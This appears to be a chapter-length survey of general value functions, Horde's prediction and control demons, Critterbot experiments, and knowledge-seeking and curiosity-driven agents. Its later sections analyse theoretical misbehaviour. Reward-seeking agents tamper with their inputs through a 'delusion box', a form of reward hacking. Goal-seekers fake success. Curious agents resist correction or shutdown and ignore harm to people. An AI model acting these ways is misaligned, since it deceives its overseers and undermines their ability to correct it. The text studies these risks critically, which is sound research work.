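$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,r,z) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a,\ A_{t+1:T-1}\sim\pi,\ T\sim\gamma\,]$

The value $q$ is the total the agent would collect on average if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then followed the policy $\pi$ until termination, which $\gamma$ determines.

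Ordinary discounting is the special case in which $\gamma$ is the same everywhere. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the question has a one in ten chance of ending at each step, and a reward counts only if the question is still open when it arrives. In the three-square corridor, the reward for leaving the far end comes on the third step from square one. The probability that the question is still open then is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same value that discounting gave.

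When a question ends, nothing happens to the robot. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a race, where a question can end at the halfway point while the runner carries on, or where the runner's spouse wants to know when the runner will be home for dinner. A few examples show how much the four functions can express. The two about the lamp come from a later paper by the same group and concern a robot that follows the walls of its pen:

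| Question | Policy | Cumulant | Ends when | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many more moves will this game last? | The player's own | 1 per move | The game is over | 0 |
| How long until I reach an obstacle? | Always drive forward | 1 per step | The front proximity sensor passes a threshold | 0 |
| How much power will I use on the way to the lamp? | Follow the wall | Power drawn by the motors | The light sensor is at its maximum, or with a 5% chance at each step | 0 |
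| How hot will the second motor be when I get to the lamp? | Follow the wall | 0 | The same | The motor's temperature |

Each question has a correct answer, the true value of $q$, even if nobody can calculate it. An agent's estimate counts as knowledge to the extent that it is close to that answer. This gives Sutton's earlier conditional predictions a precise standard of truth that involves only the agent's own signals and actions.

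White's doctoral thesis, *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (2015), which Sutton supervised, reduces the four functions to three. The terminal reward $z$ matters only if the question ends, so you can add $(1-\gamma(s))\,z(s)$ to the cumulant and drop $z$ as a separate function. White credits Joseph Modayil with noticing this. Lecture notes from McGill University (2022) use the three-function version.

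### Counting the steps to a wall

The obstacle question shows how an agent can learn an answer before it knows the outcome. Each of the robot's time steps lasts about 30 milliseconds. If the robot is ten steps from the point where its proximity sensor passes the threshold, the return is the sum of ten 1s, or 10, which represents about 0.3 seconds of driving.

In the experiment, Sutton and colleagues divided the range of the front sensor into 26 regions, so the program in effect had to learn one number per region for driving forward. Suppose its current guess is 20 steps in one region and 16 in the next, and the robot drives forward from the first to the second. That took one step, and the guess is now 16 more, so the better-informed guess, or target, for the first region is 17. The error is 17 − 20 = −3. They used a step size of 0.3, so the guess for the first region falls by 0.9 to 19.1.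 On the last step before the wall, $\gamma$ becomes 0, so the guess for the new region is not counted and the target is just 1.

This question has a finite answer only because the pen has walls. In an open field, the robot would never reach an obstacle and the count would be infinite. This is a more serious version of the problem with the bus that never comes. Adding a small chance of ending at every step, as in the motor-power question, keeps the number finite, but it is then no longer simply the time to an obstacle.

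### Facts and skills

Horde is a system of many small learners, called demons, that each learn the answer to one question from the same stream of data. The two kinds of demon differ in where their policy comes from. A prediction demon is given a policy, such as "always drive forward", and learns to predict what would follow from it. A control demon's policy is to take the action that it currently estimates will lead to the highest return. As its estimates improve, so does the policy, and the demon learns how to maximize its return. Sutton and colleagues compare what prediction demons learn to facts, while control demons learn how to achieve goals.

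Every control demon therefore has its own goal, and its cumulant plays the same role as reward does for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. A system that learns about more than reward can thus contain thousands of small reward maximizers, many of them with incompatible goals. However, a demon's policy moves the robot only if someone puts that demon in charge. The robot in these experiments had no overall reward, because the purpose was to see what it could learn.

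Demons can refer to one another. A control demon might learn to follow walls, and a prediction demon could then use its policy to learn whether following this wall as far as possible will lead somewhere bright. One demon's prediction can also help define what another demon predicts. Suppose one demon learns the probability of a high bump-sensor reading within a few seconds of random movement, which is a reasonable stand-in for "near an obstacle". A second demon predicts whether the robot will be near an obstacle after following a wall to its end. Its cumulant is 0, and its terminal reward is the first demon's estimate at the end of the wall, for example 0.8.

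Ring's twelve layers repeat this step, and an error can spread from one layer to the next. In the example, if the real chance of a bump is 0.3, the wall demon can predict its own target perfectly and still be wrong about obstacles. Sutton and colleagues described such combinations but reported no experiments with them.

### Learning about what the robot is not doing

Off-policy learning lets a demon learn whenever the robot follows part of its policy. Without it, most demons would wait a very long time for the robot to follow their policies from start to finish. Suppose a robot chooses at random between driving forward, reversing and resting, and a question concerns ten forward steps in a row. The chance of that sequence starting at any given moment is 1 in $3^{10}$, or about 1 in 59,000. But the robot drives forward on a third of its steps, and the demon can learn from each of them. In *Acquiring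 a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, Modayil, White and colleagues give the example of a car that learns how long it takes to brake to a complete stop. With off-policy learning, it can learn whenever the driver touches the brakes, even if the car doesn't stop.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning can fail badly in this setting. An agent with many sensors cannot store a separate estimate for every situation, so it describes each situation by a list of features and computes its estimate as a weighted sum of them. Situations that share a feature share a weight, so changing one estimate changes others.

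An invented example shows how this can fail. An agent has to estimate the return for walking forward through two squares and out of a door. There is no reward, so the correct estimate is 0 in both squares. The agent calculates its estimate by multiplying a single weight by a feature, which is 1 in the first square and 2 in the second. The weight starts at 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. When the agent steps from the first square to the second, the error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so the weight rises to 1.08, away from 0. When it then walks out of the door, its estimate is 2.16 but the outcome is 0, so the weight falls by 0.1 × 2.16 × 2 = 0.432, to 0.648. If the agent always walks forward, the weight shrinks by about a third on every pass and soon gets close to 0.

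Now suppose the agent turns back at the second square nine times out of ten. The question is about walking forward, so turning back provides no correction, and the agent makes ten upward updates for each downward one. Ten increases of 8% take the weight from 1 to about 2.16, and the single step through the door brings it down only to about 1.30. After ten such rounds the weight is above 13. It keeps growing because the agent visits the squares in proportions that do not match the policy it is learning about, even though each update is sensible by itself.

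Researchers had known about this kind of failure since the 1990s, but the methods that avoided it needed much more computation as the number of features grew. In 2008, Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei presented the first temporal-difference method that stays stable with off-policy data and weighted sums of features, and needs computation only in proportion to the number of weights, in *A Convergent O(n) Algorithm for Off-policy Temporal-difference Learning*. This method is the breakthrough Sutton mentions in his talk.

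### The GQ(λ) update

Horde uses a descendant of that method. Maei and Sutton (2010), in *GQ(lambda)*, hoped that it would bring them closer to a universal algorithm for learning predictions grounded in experience. Each demon has a list of weights $\theta$ that produces its answer, a second list $w$ that corrects the learning, and a memory trace $e$. Write $\phi_t$ for the features of the current situation and action, and $b$ for the policy that the robot actually follows. After each step the demon calculates

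$\bar\phi_t = \sum_a \pi(S_{t+1},a)\,\phi(S_{t+1},a)$

$\delta_t = r(S_{t+1}) + (1-\gamma(S_{t+1}))\,z(S_{t+1}) + \gamma(S_{t+1})\,\theta^\top\bar\phi_t - \theta^\top\phi_t$

The average $\bar\phi_t$ contains the features of the actions that the demon's policy would take next, whatever the robot does. For a question about driving forward, the demon uses its estimate for driving forward from the new position, even if the robot is about to turn. The error $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error from the corridor, with the terminal reward added in proportion to the chance that the question ends here.

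The trace determines which earlier situations share in the update:

$e_t = \phi_t + \gamma(S_t)\,\lambda\,\dfrac{\pi(S_t,A_t)}{b(S_t,A_t)}\,e_{t-1}$

The trace is the current features plus a faded copy of the earlier ones, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they fade. The fraction is how much off-policy learning weights each action. If the prediction is about always driving forward and the robot does so a third of the time, the fraction is 3 for a forward step and 0 for reversing. A 0 erases the old trace, because what happens after the robot reverses is not evidence about driving forward from its earlier positions.

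The demon then changes both lists of weights:

$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\,[\,\delta_t e_t - \gamma(S_{t+1})(1-\lambda)(w^\top e_t)\,\bar\phi_t\,]$

$w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,[\,\delta_t e_t - (w^\top\phi_t)\,\phi_t\,]$

Without the term containing $w$, the update to $\theta$ would be the ordinary one, which moves the estimate towards the better-informed guess. The weights $w$ learn to predict the error from the features. When they predict that an estimate will keep rising, the correction changes $\theta$ to lower the next situation's estimate, which is pulling the first one up.

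In the example with the two squares and $\lambda$ at 0, the correction reduces each upward step from 8% to about 2.9% once $w$ has settled. Ten of these steps raise the weight by about a third, and the step through the door then leaves it about a fifth lower than before the ten steps, so the estimate now shrinks towards the correct answer of 0.

In *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*, Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues extended the approach to policies that change as the agent learns, as control demons require. Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues report in *Prediction in Intelligence* that many later projects have used general value functions with older methods such as Q-learning, so not everyone has needed the newer methods.

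### Four experiments with the Critterbot

The Alberta laboratory built a robot called the Critterbot for this research. It is shaped like a comma, moves on three wheels that let it slide in any direction, and can drive into walls for hours without damage. The researchers kept it mostly in a wooden pen about two metres on a side. Its sensors measure things like light, heat, magnetic fields, distance to nearby objects and motor temperature. At ten readings a second, 53 sensor signals produce about 1.9 million numbers an hour, while a single reward signal produces 36,000.

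Sutton and colleagues began with the obstacle question. They repeatedly drove the robot towards a wall and compared the demon's prediction with the number of steps the robot then took. The two matched closely in all three plotted regions of the sensor's range.

They then had a demon predict how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The robot alternated between full speed and rest, first on carpet. After 338 visits to the high-speed region, the researchers hung the robot in the air, and after 534 they put it on a wooden floor. After each change, the demon's estimate moved to the new stopping time without anyone programming in the change. Sutton had wanted this kind of self-correction since 2001. But each of these two experiments ran only one demon, using features the researchers had chosen to suit its question.

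The strongest evidence for off-policy learning came from control demons. For 100,000 steps, or nearly three hours, the robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random, with a tendency to repeat its last action. Eight control demons learned from this behavior, each trying to maximize a different sensor reading. The researchers periodically paused the learning, gave a demon control for 250 steps and measured its return, doing this ten times from each of three starting angles. By the end, all eight policies were close to the best possible. The demon for a proximity sensor near the tail turned the robot until that sensor faced a wall, then stopped, while the demon for wheel speed kept the robot spinning.

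A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps to perform comparably well, so learning the eight policies one after another would have taken about 200,000 steps. Learning them together took 100,000, half as long. Learning together would have been slower with fewer than four demons, but its advantage grows with larger numbers because additional demons use the same 100,000 steps, provided that random turning gives them relevant data.

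For the last experiment, the robot moved at random around its pen for 61,200 half-second steps, about eight and a half hours, with a bright light at one side. A control demon went through the recorded data twice to learn how to maximize the front light sensor's reading. The researchers then placed the robot at the centre of the pen with its back to the light and let the learned policy control it. The robot typically turned at once and headed for the light. Across seven pairs of runs, light readings were much higher under the learned policy than under random movement. The robot had never followed this policy while collecting the data. Because the demon learned from stored data, the experiment did not test learning in real time.

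Sutton and colleagues reported running thousands of demons in real time on laptops, but their four experiments used at most eight at once. White and two co-authors later pointed out that each experiment also had its own settings, features and way of behaving, which would be impractical for thousands of predictions.

### Thousands of predictions on a laptop

In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) tested large numbers of predictions. "Nexting" is a psychology term for the way people and other animals constantly predict what is about to happen to them, such as the next note of a melody. The paper cites sensory preconditioning, which Brogden found in his dogs, as evidence that animals learn such predictions even between signals that do not matter to them.

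The robot followed the walls of its pen, passing a lamp in one corner about every 40 seconds, and took a random action 5% of the time. It learned 2,160 predictions at once, all using the same 6,065 features and the same settings. The predictions covered all 53 sensor signals and 487 of the features, each over spans of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. A constant value of $\gamma$ sets each span. With $\gamma$ at 0.9875, the span averages 1/(1 − 0.9875) = 80 steps, which is 8 seconds.

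A cycle of learning and predicting took 55 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, within the 100 available. Most of the improvement in the predictions came in the first 30 minutes of a run of 3 hours and 20 minutes. By the end, the error of the 8-second light prediction was almost as low as that of the best possible fixed weights, which the researchers calculated afterwards from the whole recording. When a prediction is poor, this comparison shows whether the learner needs more experience, because it does worse than the best weights, or better features, because even the best weights predict poorly.

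In the later paper by Modayil, White and colleagues, all 2,160 predictions ended up more accurate than the best constant guess, which is a low bar. The light sensor results are more impressive, because the prediction rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it left the light. Kearney and Pilarski's trial with the elbow joint suggests that we cannot tell from the average errors how many of the other predictions anticipated changes in this way. White's thesis extended the experiment to about 6,000 predictions.

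Nexting did not need off-policy learning, because every question was about the robot's current behaviour. The robot therefore learned only what happens when it follows the walls of one pen.

### A thousand policies

In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) used off-policy learning to learn large numbers of predictions. They started with five simple policies: always drive forward, reverse, turn one way, turn the other way, or stay still. For each policy, the robot learned to predict all 53 sensor signals over three time spans, 795 predictions in all, while it moved at random. At each step, it could update only the 159 predictions about the action it had just taken.

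To check the predictions, the researchers interrupted the random movement every five seconds on average. The robot followed one of the five policies for five seconds, then took two seconds to return to the middle of the pen. Over 7.3 hours, the average error fell below that of a constant guess, and no prediction diverged. Some had diverged in earlier runs with larger step sizes for the predictions or smaller ones for the correcting weights, so stability still depended on choosing the step sizes carefully.

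These tests took up half the robot's time, and they do not scale. Testing a two-second prediction takes more than 30 seconds, so testing each of a thousand policies once would take over eight hours. White and colleagues therefore estimated progress from quantities each demon already had, namely its recent errors and its second list of weights. They compared this estimate with real tests on 265 of the predictions. When they wiped the learned weights partway through, both measures rose and then fell again, but the estimate reacted more slowly.

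They then generated 1,000 random policies and gave the robot a question about each. The whole system took 85 milliseconds per cycle on a desktop computer, and the estimated error clearly fell over seven hours of data.

This shows that a robot can run a thousand off-policy learners in real time, but not that their predictions were accurate. The internal measure can fall to zero while the predictions are still wrong, because it ignores any error that the features make unavoidable. White and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the measure with the real tests. In his verification principle, Sutton had proposed that a machine check a prediction by following the policy and seeing what happens. A robot learning about a thousand policies doesn't have time to follow them all, so it has to judge most of its knowledge by how well successive predictions agree with each other and with the signals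 in between.

Degris and Modayil (2012), in *Scaling-Up Knowledge for a Cognizant Robot*, report a smaller test that did use real outcomes. Twenty demons predicted sensor readings under seven constant actions, and all of them eventually did better on separate data than the best constant prediction. The researchers also found that computing time grew in proportion to the number of demons, up to several thousand.

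### Predicting which joint a person will move

The first practical use was on a robot arm. Some people who have lost an arm control a powered prosthesis with signals from their remaining muscles. They usually have too few separate signals to control every joint at once, so they use one signal to step through the joints in a fixed order until they reach the one they want. Modayil, White and colleagues describe an experiment with a table-top arm used to train new amputees, in which the user had to switch between four joints.

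The system made one prediction per joint, of how much that joint would move over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. After 15 minutes of learning, the joint with the highest prediction was often the one the user chose next. The researchers then calculated how long switching would have taken if the arm had offered the joints in order of these predictions:

| Order of joints | Time spent switching |
|---|---|
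| As observed in the experiment | 10.40 minutes |
| Best possible fixed order (projected) | 9.98 minutes |
| Order by prediction (projected) | 8.49 minutes |

They chose the best fixed order with hindsight, which makes it a demanding baseline. They estimated a potential saving of 14.3% of switching time, or 7.2% of the roughly 20-minute experiment. This estimate is projected from recorded data and assumes that the user would behave the same way if the joint order kept changing. An order that changes by itself could confuse people, and the researchers acknowledge that users would need adequate feedback. Still, the experiment gives a reason to learn continuously, because people use the arm for different tasks and do the same task in different ways.

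### What the answers are for

Apart from the arm, the experiments mostly measured how well a robot could learn answers. Sutton and colleagues write that they made "only suggestive comments" about using the knowledge, which they call an important limitation. They showed that a robot can follow a single control demon's policy. They also suggested, but did not build, a robot that could combine predictions of impact and stopping time to drive more safely.

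Degris and Modayil suggest several uses for demons, all as future directions. A robot could take a sudden large error in a demon's answer as a sign that something new is happening. Features that many demons rely on are probably worth keeping, and a demon's answer can itself serve as a feature, as in predictive state representations. Demons could also support planning. Degris and Modayil admit that it is not obvious how such low-level knowledge supports tasks like reading and playing chess.

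Planning mattered most to the original argument. Sutton's talk abstract describes the predictions together as a detailed model of the world that can support planning, and *Experience-Oriented Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes planning as comparing alternative future experiences. But an agent cannot necessarily plan with a large collection of predictions. To look two moves ahead, it has to predict the situation after the first move in enough detail to make a prediction about the second. The nexting robot predicted 487 of its 6,065 features, and only for wall-following. It could predict that the light would rise in a few seconds, but it could not work out from these predictions whether cutting across the pen would get it to the light sooner. Transition models of options would supply the missing predictions, and Sutton and colleagues named them as future work.

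People also chose the questions in all these experiments, or wrote the program that generated them at random. Sutton only later made it part of his plan for the agent to choose its own subtasks. The researchers decided which demon controlled the robot and when. In the spinning experiment, the robot had learned to reach eight different goals, but without an overall reward it had no basis for preferring any of them.

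## Agents rewarded for gaining knowledge, from 2011

One way to give a robot like the Critterbot an overall goal is to reward it for learning. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared this goal with three others in a setting where an agent can tamper with its own senses. They found that gaining knowledge and predicting well lead to opposite behaviour, even though they sound like nearly the same goal.

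### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It discards the programs that its observations contradict, then takes the action with the best expected result under the rest. No computer can run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what a very capable agent would do in pursuit of a given goal.

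They placed an imaginary device called the delusion box between the agent and the world, where it can change observations before they reach the agent. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program to run. The box stands for any shortcut a capable agent could use to control its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward. It is an extreme case of what people now call reward hacking.

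The reward-seeking agent uses the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may do this even when it isn't certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get by leaving the box alone if it does exist. Relying on the box brings an expected reward of at least $P$ per step. Ignoring it brings at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes the agent would always get the full reward in a world without a box. Relying on the box is therefore better when $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

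The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal takes 20 steps, but using the box to produce convincing false observations takes only 5. Faking success then earns a reward $2^{15}$ times as large, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks the chance that one exists is only 1 in 30,000.

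The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. Once it calculates that a box probably exists, it programs the box to show something simple, like an endless row of zeros, so that its predictions are always correct. This does more damage than the reward-seeker's cheating because the prediction-seeker can no longer observe its real surroundings, whereas the reward-seeker has to alter only the reward and can still see everything else.

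The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs that are still consistent with its history $h$. Suppose four possible worlds remain, each with a weight of 1/4. Looking through a window would rule out two of them and leave a total weight of 1/2. Opening a door would show something different in each world and leave 1/4, so the agent opens the door. If all four worlds contain a delusion box and the agent sets the box to show zeros, the agent will see zeros in all four and rule out none.

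Ring and Orseau argue informally for much of this, and claim only that an optimal knowledge-seeker would not use the box consistently. It might still try the box briefly to learn how it works. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau gave the intuition that an agent can fake a reward but can't plant new knowledge in the world, because it already knows what it planted. He suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

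Bill Hibbard disagrees in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He proposes defining an agent's utility on its model of the world, not directly on its observations. An agent that cares about a patient's health would then see that the delusion box changes the agent's observations without helping the patient. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. I think he's right that agents other than knowledge-seekers can resist the box.

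### Telling knowledge from noise

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) developed the knowledge-seeker into a formal theory. The agent needs no teacher and no reward, and its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau proved that it succeeds in the long run for a certain class of planning horizons. But it works only in deterministic worlds, where nothing happens by chance.

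In a world with chance, each hypothesis $\nu$ gives an observation $e$ some probability $\nu(e)$. If the agent's weight on that hypothesis is $w_\nu$, its overall probability for the observation is

$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e)$

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe two agents of the 2011 type, with utilities $-\xi$ and $-\log \xi$, where $\xi$ is the probability the agent assigned to what it observed. Both agents therefore do best when they observe something they thought improbable. These utilities treat an observation the same way whether it was improbable because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true or because the true hypothesis is itself random. If the agent flips a coin ten times and already knows that the coin is fair, $\xi$ falls to 1/1,024 and its utility rises, although it has learned nothing. A television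 tuned to no station produces far more random observations than a coin, and Orseau told Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent might stare at one forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired this with an agent called KL-KSA, which measures changes in its own beliefs:

$u = \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{after}})$

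Ent is the entropy of the agent's weights, which measures in bits how uncertain the agent is about which hypothesis is true. Flipping a coin that the agent knows is fair doesn't change the weights, so it earns no reward. If the agent instead thinks it equally likely that a coin is fair or that it lands heads nine times in ten, the first flip carries 0.88 bits of surprise on average but reduces the agent's uncertainty by only about 0.15 bits. Further flips can never bring the expected total reduction above 1 bit, because the agent was only 1 bit uncertain at the start, but the total surprise keeps growing as the agent keeps flipping.

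Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Sutton wanted off-policy learning to do the same, though his robots' learning had to run on a laptop.

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of these agents in a small maze where one tile gave a reward at random with probability 3/4. In some runs, the agents were given the layout and were uncertain only about where this tile was. Once they found it, its random rewards were the only unpredictable thing left, and the two surprise-seeking agents stayed there. KL-KSA had nothing more to learn and wandered. In other runs, the agents were not given the layout, and KL-KSA explored considerably more than the others. In one of these runs it found the reward tile within 36 steps, ignored it, and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440.

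These agents are still idealized. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that if the agent plans only up to a fixed time, a program can find a nearly optimal policy by repeatedly improving its guesses, but there is no general way to tell when the guesses are good enough. They also discuss BayesExp, an agent that still pursues reward but switches to knowledge-seeking whenever it expects to learn enough. This helps it avoid a problem with AIXI, which sometimes stops exploring too early and permanently misses better rewards. In the long run, BayesExp's average performance approaches the best possible.

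### The dark room

Practical agents can't keep track of every possible program, so researchers have tried rewarding simpler quantities, such as the size of the agent's prediction errors. Rewarding either small errors or large ones can fail badly.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and can choose between two rooms. One has a window onto a street, and even after long practice the agent can predict only 80% of what it will see there. The other is dark. In 100 steps the agent earns 80 at the window and 100 in the dark, so it goes into the dark room and stays. An empty, dark room is enough to produce the same effect as a delusion box.

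This is the dark-room problem, known mostly from debates about the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to minimize surprise. Friston's answer is that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal that expects to eat and move around would find it very surprising to sit hungry in the dark. It would therefore leave the room, but only because its expectations serve as goals. An artificial agent that learned its expectations purely from experience would come to expect darkness after enough time in the dark.

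A knowledge-seeking agent avoids the dark room because there is nothing to learn there. Orseau told Muehlhauser about a similar case, in which an agent jumps into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does. The agent would then predict perfectly, but a knowledge-seeking agent gives such a jump no value.

### The noisy television

The agent could instead be rewarded for surprise. A television next to a corridor of 20 unexplored rooms shows one of 16 pictures at random at each step, so each picture surprises the agent by 4 bits. A room also surprises the agent by 4 bits on the first visit, but by nothing after that. Over 100 steps, the television provides 400 bits of surprise and the corridor at most 80.

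According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber's original 1991 formulation of artificial curiosity used prediction errors as reward in this way, and the problem with noise quickly became apparent. A University of Oxford lecture handout uses Schmidhuber's example of a screen of white noise to argue against treating curiosity as a drive to consume information. The screen is full of information in the technical sense, because nobody can compress its signal, so such a drive ought to make it fascinating. The handout's author takes curiosity to be a desire for knowledge instead.

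Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. The agents' only reward was their error in predicting the next screen. They predicted a compressed description of the screen rather than its pixels, to keep irrelevant detail out of the error. Agents that learned this description for themselves scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. When agents trained this way controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

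Burda and colleagues suggest that this works partly because game designers place new things where they will lead players forward. In some games the curious agents did worse than agents that acted at random.

The researchers then tested the television in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents that were also curious typically ended up reaching it every time. Adding a television and an action that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, though some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

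The problem would remain even if nothing in the world happened by chance. Burda and colleagues point out that something predictable can look like noise to an agent whose model is too weak or that can't see enough of what is going on.

### Learning progress

An agent rewarded only when its predictions improve should avoid both problems. The dark room is already perfectly predictable and static never becomes predictable, so the agent's predictions can't improve in either case. This kind of reward is called learning progress, and Schmidhuber proposed a form of it, also in 1991, as the first fix.

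Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give a recent version. Their agent has a network that predicts the next observation, which they update at regular intervals. A second network learns how large the first one's errors were before its latest update. The reward is

$r = (\text{expected log error before the update}) - (\text{log error now})$

Suppose the agent's error in predicting what lies behind a door falls from 8 to 4. The reward is $\log 8 - \log 4$, or about 0.69. If the error for the television stays at 8 after the update, the reward is 0. Once the agent knows the room behind the door, the error there also stops falling, and the agent has a reason to try the next door.

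Hou and colleagues compared this with other kinds of curiosity in a simulated car that can roll around a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. They measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| What the agent gets reward for | Without noise | With noise |
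|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Being far from remembered situations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Error about things its actions affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress held up best under noise, although its results varied so much between runs that its lead over disagreement is uncertain. Without noise, all three other methods in the table explored more. Whether learning progress is the better choice therefore depends on how noisy the environment is, and the real world has plenty of noise.

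They also link the reward to the information gain that KL-KSA pursues. Under simplifying assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and it is zero only when the agent has gained none. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the result gives only a lower bound on the reward, so a large reward doesn't guarantee that the agent learned a lot.

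Measured progress can mislead an agent in other ways. In some subjects, its errors take a long time to start falling, and until then the subject looks just like static. An agent that forgets can also collect reward for learning the same thing again. Orseau's claim that an agent can't fake new knowledge holds for a reasoner that updates its beliefs perfectly, but a real agent only estimates its own progress, and that estimate can be wrong or open to tampering.

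### Sutton's position

Sutton wants learning progress to be part of reward. When Patel asked him in 2025 what the reward function of a general agent would be, he answered that it is arbitrary and could be winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He added that there should be a component for the agent's increasing understanding of its environment. He does not think prediction alone is enough, and told Patel that a system that only makes accurate predictions has no substantive goal.

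Sutton expanded on this in an interview at a conference in China in July 2026, which 金 (2026) published as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. He described a baby that crawls about inspecting toys. It sets itself small problems, notices when it can learn nothing more from a toy, gets bored and moves on to another. He thinks it would be transformative to build agents that can measure their own learning progress and turn it into an internal reward.

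The agent's total reward is usually a weighted sum, $r = r^{e} + \beta\, r^{i}$, where $r^e$ is the reward from outside, $r^i$ is the reward for learning, and $\beta$ sets how much learning counts. Burda and colleagues rewarded prediction error with a weight of 0.01 in five Atari games where points are rare, and adding this reward improved the score in four. The sum is still a single number for the agent to accumulate, so Sutton can add curiosity without giving up the reward hypothesis.

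However, the combined agent loses some of the knowledge-seeker's protection against the delusion box. It can still fake $r^e$ by setting the reward signal to its maximum, and because it doesn't need to alter anything else, it can go on exploring the real world for $r^i$.

### Would a curious agent be safe for people?

Elon Musk has made the best-known case that it would. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest approach is to build a maximally curious AI that tries to understand the universe. He reasoned that such an AI would keep humanity around because the universe is much more interesting with humanity in it.

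Research on knowledge-seekers gives this some support. An agent that learns from the real world has less reason to retreat into a delusion than one that seeks reward. Orseau and colleagues also proved that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A similar agent would plausibly be reluctant to destroy something complicated that it hadn't finished studying.

An agent rewarded for gaining knowledge can be interested in people without caring how they fare. Suppose it thinks a new drug is equally likely to be harmless or deadly. If it gives someone the drug and observes the result, it gains 1 bit whether the person lives or dies, and the formula includes no penalty for a death. Even if the agent could learn as much from a slow, careful trial, it would have no reason to prefer the trial, and it would have a reason to avoid it if it could use the time saved to learn something else.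 In the maze of Aslanides and colleagues, KL-KSA walked past the tile that dispensed reward because it valued only information. It would likewise ignore anything else people value that had nothing new to teach it.

Interest also runs out. The writer Scott Alexander, replying to Musk in 2023, pointed out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, but went back to unpleasant experiments once they knew. Rewarding learning progress makes this problem worse, because it is designed to make an agent lose interest in whatever it has understood. Musk also compares a world with humans only to a world without them. A curious agent would compare keeping humans with everything else it could do with the same land and energy, some of which might teach it more.

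An agent rewarded for gaining knowledge may also resist being switched off or corrected. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites a series of theoretical arguments that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, gives a system reasons to preserve itself and seek power. These arguments apply to knowledge too. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeker, with its faked reward secure, then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeker doesn't, since it learns nothing from merely surviving, but to go on learning it still has to prevent the environment from modifying it. That environment includes the people who want to correct it. Being switched off for good would also count as an inescapable trap.

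In their Atari experiments, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying carried no penalty. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because it sent them back to the beginning, which they already knew well and could predict.

I don't think any of this makes curiosity more dangerous than other goals, but it does mean that something else in the design has to protect people. Csaky (2026) proposes a research programme that goes some way towards this. Learning progress drives the agent, but under explicit physical and computational costs, and Csaky treats the agent as part of a larger system of people and tools meant to extend what the people can sense, understand and do. Much then depends on how heavily the design weighs curiosity when it conflicts with what the people want.

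## Experiments with extra predictions in deep reinforcement learning, from 2016

A curious agent gets extra reward for learning. Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and give the agent more things to predict while it works. From 2016 on, researchers tried this in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network with many layers turns raw input, such as a game screen, into actions and value estimates. People designed the Horde robot's features, but a deep network has to learn its own. Learning them takes a lot of data, but reward provides very little of it.

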